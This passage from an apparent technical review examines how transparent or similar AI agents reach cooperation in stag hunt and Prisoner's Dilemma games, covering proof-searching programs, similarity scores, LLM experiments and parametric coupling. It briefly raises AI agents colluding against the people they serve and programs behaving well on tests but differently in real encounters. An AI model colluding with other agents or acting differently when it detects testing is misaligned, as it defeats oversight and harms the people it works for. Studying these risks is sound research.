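Every simulated population reached full cooperation at or above these thresholds, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium, and none did below them. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, for example, all populations defected at a transparency of 0.47 and all cooperated at 0.48. In a few narrow ranges below the thresholds, populations with behavioural signals kept cycling, and both agents cooperated in about 20 percent of meetings.

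More cautious programs need more transparency because their beliefs must give less weight to the uncooperative alternatives. A program with a caution of 1 needs full transparency, because with anything less its belief still gives every program in the library some weight.

Small details of the setup can change these results. The outcomes of some pairings depend on an unsolved question about how long certain proofs must be. Duclaux and colleagues report results that assume one answer. Under the other answer, high transparency still leads to cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold at each level of caution. Even at full transparency, adding two programs that each defect only against one particular proof-searching program reduced the share of populations that reached full cooperation from 100 to 97.5 percent.

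The thresholds in the table don't apply to the running game, because all stag is an equilibrium there at every level of transparency, including zero. The outcomes of the pairings at full transparency still apply, since the programs don't refer to payoffs. With the running game's payoffs, the proof-searching program DUPOC earns at least as much as the always-hare program against each of the eight programs, and more against three of them, including DUPOC itself. Under the replicator dynamics, it therefore drives out the always-hare program in this larger library too (own reasoning from the paper's table of outcomes).

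This is no longer guaranteed once transparency is partial. DUPOC could then mistake a hare hunter for a willing partner and hunt stag alone.

Duclaux and colleagues worry that agents able to cooperate in this way could collude against the people whose interests they are supposed to protect.

### Seeing only how alike two agents are

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that know little about their partner except a single number, usually noisy, that measures how much their policies differ. A simple policy cooperates if the number is no higher than a limit θ and defects otherwise.

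Their main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1. Each agent sees the difference between the two limits plus a random number between 0 and 1. If both limits are 1, the agents always cooperate. If one agent lowers its limit to 0.9, the difference becomes 0.1. That agent then cooperates 80 percent of the time and its partner 90 percent, and its average payoff falls from 3 to 2.9 (own arithmetic). An agent that becomes more inclined to defect also becomes less like its partner, so the partner defects more too.

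The same policies work in the running game. If both hunters use a limit of 1, they always hunt stag. If a hunter with a limit of 1 meets one with a limit of 0, who always hunts hare, it sees a number above 1 and takes a hare. It risks nothing, so its threshold against hare hunters is zero. Lower shared limits are less useful because each hunter's noise is independent, so the two sometimes choose differently. With a shared limit below 0.75, either hunter would do better by always hunting hare (own arithmetic).

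Oesterheld and colleagues prove that seeing a difference number can sustain the same range of outcomes as seeing the full code, given a suitable measure of difference. They also prove that under some conditions, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff, and any other undominated equilibrium gives that payoff too. This second result would help with equilibrium selection, but it requires that each player's action add a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other player does. That means a + d = b + c, whereas in every stag hunt a + d is larger than b + c (own reasoning), so the result does not apply to stag hunts.

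The number can provably support cooperation, but neural networks had difficulty learning to use it. Oesterheld and colleagues trained networks on a complex Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −5. The two networks took turns learning to do better against each other. In all 26 runs from random starting networks, they ended near mutual defection. Cooperating with similar partners is worthwhile only if the partner already does the same, so neither network gained by starting.

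The researchers then pretrained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. After this pretraining, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff across all 28 was about −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully at first but unlearned some of this cooperation when they trained against each other.

This preparation should suit the running game. The best policy is to hunt stag against a copy and hare against a random partner that hunts stag half the time. A network that learned both would hunt stag with similar partners and hare with different ones. It would also be less likely to unlearn this, because stag is the best reply to a partner who hunts stag (own reasoning).

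Language models also respond to similarity, although not always sensibly. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to their partner, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, six models always defected at 0 percent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. In the stag hunt, the score mattered mainly when it was low, perhaps because the models were already inclined to hunt stag unless a low score suggested their partner would act differently.

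Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still responded to the score when the prompt said that it came from random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored such scores, but when the score was 100 percent they still cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively. Trusting a meaningless score is the harmful kind of misreading, because the agent may hunt stag with a partner that hunts hare and get nothing.

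Kundu and colleagues also define an equilibrium for agents that treat their own choice as evidence about a similar partner's. An agent considering a switch assumes that its partner will make the same switch with probability b. In the running game, a hare hunter that switches to stag expects a payoff of 4b, so all hare is not an equilibrium when b is above 0.75. All stag is an equilibrium at every b (own arithmetic).

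Whether agents should reason like this is controversial. Under causal decision theory, an agent should ignore such a correlation unless its choice causes the partner's, so it would defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma even against an exact copy of itself. In the running example, it would hunt stag if it already believed its partner was more than 75 percent likely to do so. Similarity alone doesn't justify that belief, because two hare hunters are also alike.

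### Parameters in place of programs

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, ask what happens when agents learn by gradual adjustment and their behaviour depends directly on each other's internal settings. Each agent has one adjustable number, θ. Agent 1 cooperates with probability

σ(θ₁ + γθ₂),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability and gives one half at zero. The coupling γ measures how strongly an agent's behaviour depends on its partner's number compared with its own. At γ = 0, the partner's number has no effect.

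Each agent repeatedly changes its number in the direction that raises its own expected payoff. With coupling, an increase in θ₁ makes both agents more likely to cooperate. For agents that start near a one-half chance of cooperating, learning turns towards cooperation when γ is above

γ* = (c + d − a − b) / (a + c − b − d).

For the running game, this gives (3 + 3 − 4 − 0) / (4 + 3 − 0 − 3) = 0.5. When each hunter chooses stag half the time, a hunter's payoff changes at a rate of 2 − 3 = −1 as its own probability of hunting stag increases. The payoff rises at a rate of 2 as its partner's probability increases, because the hunter is after a stag half the time and then gains 4. Raising θ is therefore beneficial if 2γ − 1 is above zero, that is, if γ is above 0.5 (own arithmetic).

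Todorov and colleagues say that cooperation is already attractive in the stag hunt because γ* is zero or less. Their stag hunt has payoffs of 3, 0, 2 and 1, which give a γ* of exactly zero and a cooperation threshold of one half. Their claim doesn't hold for the running game or any other stag hunt in which hare is risk-dominant, because γ* is positive in those games.

They compared the formula with simulations of four games, with 20 runs at each of 100 values of γ between 0 and 1.5. The coupling at which average cooperation passed one half closely matched the predictions, which were 1/7 for Chicken, and 3/7 and 5/7 for two versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. All runs started with a chance of cooperating close to one half, so they tested only the part of the theory about that starting point.

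Their more general formula shows how much the starting point matters. If two hunters in the running game start with the same probability of hunting stag, they move towards stag when that probability is above

0.75 / (1 + γ).

The threshold is 0.75 without coupling, 0.5 at γ = 0.5 and 0.375 at γ = 1. Giving the partner's reward a weight of γ/(1 + γ) would lower the threshold by the same amount, although these agents give that reward no weight (our calculation).

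No fixed coupling γ is large enough to turn learning towards stag from every start near all hare. Two hunters who each choose stag 10 percent of the time need a γ above 6.5, and the required γ grows without limit as that probability falls. A hare hunter gets 3 whatever its partner does, so it gains nothing from making its partner more cooperative. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, even a defector gains when its partner cooperates, and a coupling above two thirds turns learning towards cooperation from every equal start (own arithmetic).

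Agents can move towards an outcome that isn't an equilibrium, so Todorov and colleagues test for equilibrium by fixing one agent's number at its maximum and calculating the other's payoff over the whole permitted range. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, full cooperation passed this test at a coupling of 1.5 but failed at 0.7. In the running game, it passes at any coupling, because a hunter that lowers its number makes both itself and its partner less likely to hunt stag, and neither change helps it (own reasoning).

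The neural-network version replaces the fixed coupling with two adjustable weights, one on the agent's own number and one on its partner's. A small network adds more complicated effects that vanish near the starting point. The ratio of the partner's weight to the agent's own takes the place of γ. With this ratio fixed at 1.5, the agents behaved like those in the simpler model.

When the agents also had to learn the weights, the result depended on their initial weights. Agents that started with a ratio of 1.5 reached high payoffs, but agents that started with both weights at zero didn't reliably discover the benefits of coupling. With both weights at zero, neither agent's number has any effect near the midpoint, so there is almost no signal to learn from (own reasoning). Oesterheld and colleagues' networks had a similar problem. In both studies, agents could maintain cooperation based on inspection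 much more easily than they could discover it on their own.

### Does reading weights reveal what an agent will do?

The parametric model assumes that each agent has full access to its partner's parameters and that these affect the partner's behaviour in a fixed way. It doesn't require the agent to work out what the parameters mean, which is the hard part with a real neural network.

An agent with a copy of its partner's weights could in principle run the copy to see what it does, but the result depends on more than the weights. Kundu and colleagues point out that two language-model agents can be exact copies only if they share the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. An agent that reads only the weights could predict stag when the partner's instructions tell it to hunt hare. The partner's choice may also depend on random draws or on its own reading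 of the first agent. Such mutual reading brings back the circularity that proof search and randomly ending simulations solve for simple programs.

Feeding one network's weights into another is also difficult. Oesterheld and colleagues note that if two networks read each other's weights, at least one must accept an input at least as large as its own number of parameters, whereas most successful networks are far larger than their inputs. They knew of no successful attempt to train general-purpose networks in this way.

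Testing the partner on sample situations avoids both problems, but Duclaux and colleagues observe that a program can behave well on every test input and differently elsewhere, so testing deters bad behaviour only if the program can't tell tests from real encounters. They expect research into the internal workings of neural networks to help identify the parts of a model's computation that let others predict its behaviour.

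In the running game, though, an agent needs only to predict one choice by its partner, not to understand the partner completely, and it can tolerate an error rate of up to 25 percent once conditional hunters are common. The best model in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test predicted the behaviour of short programs correctly about 88 percent of the time. If agents predicted their partners' choices that accurately, with errors equally likely in both directions, conditional hunters would need to make up a share of about 0.44 of the population to spread among hare hunters (own arithmetic). These agents could do better by hunting stag only on strong evidence, since overlooking a willing partner lowers their payoff by 1 and trusting a hare hunter lowers it by 3.
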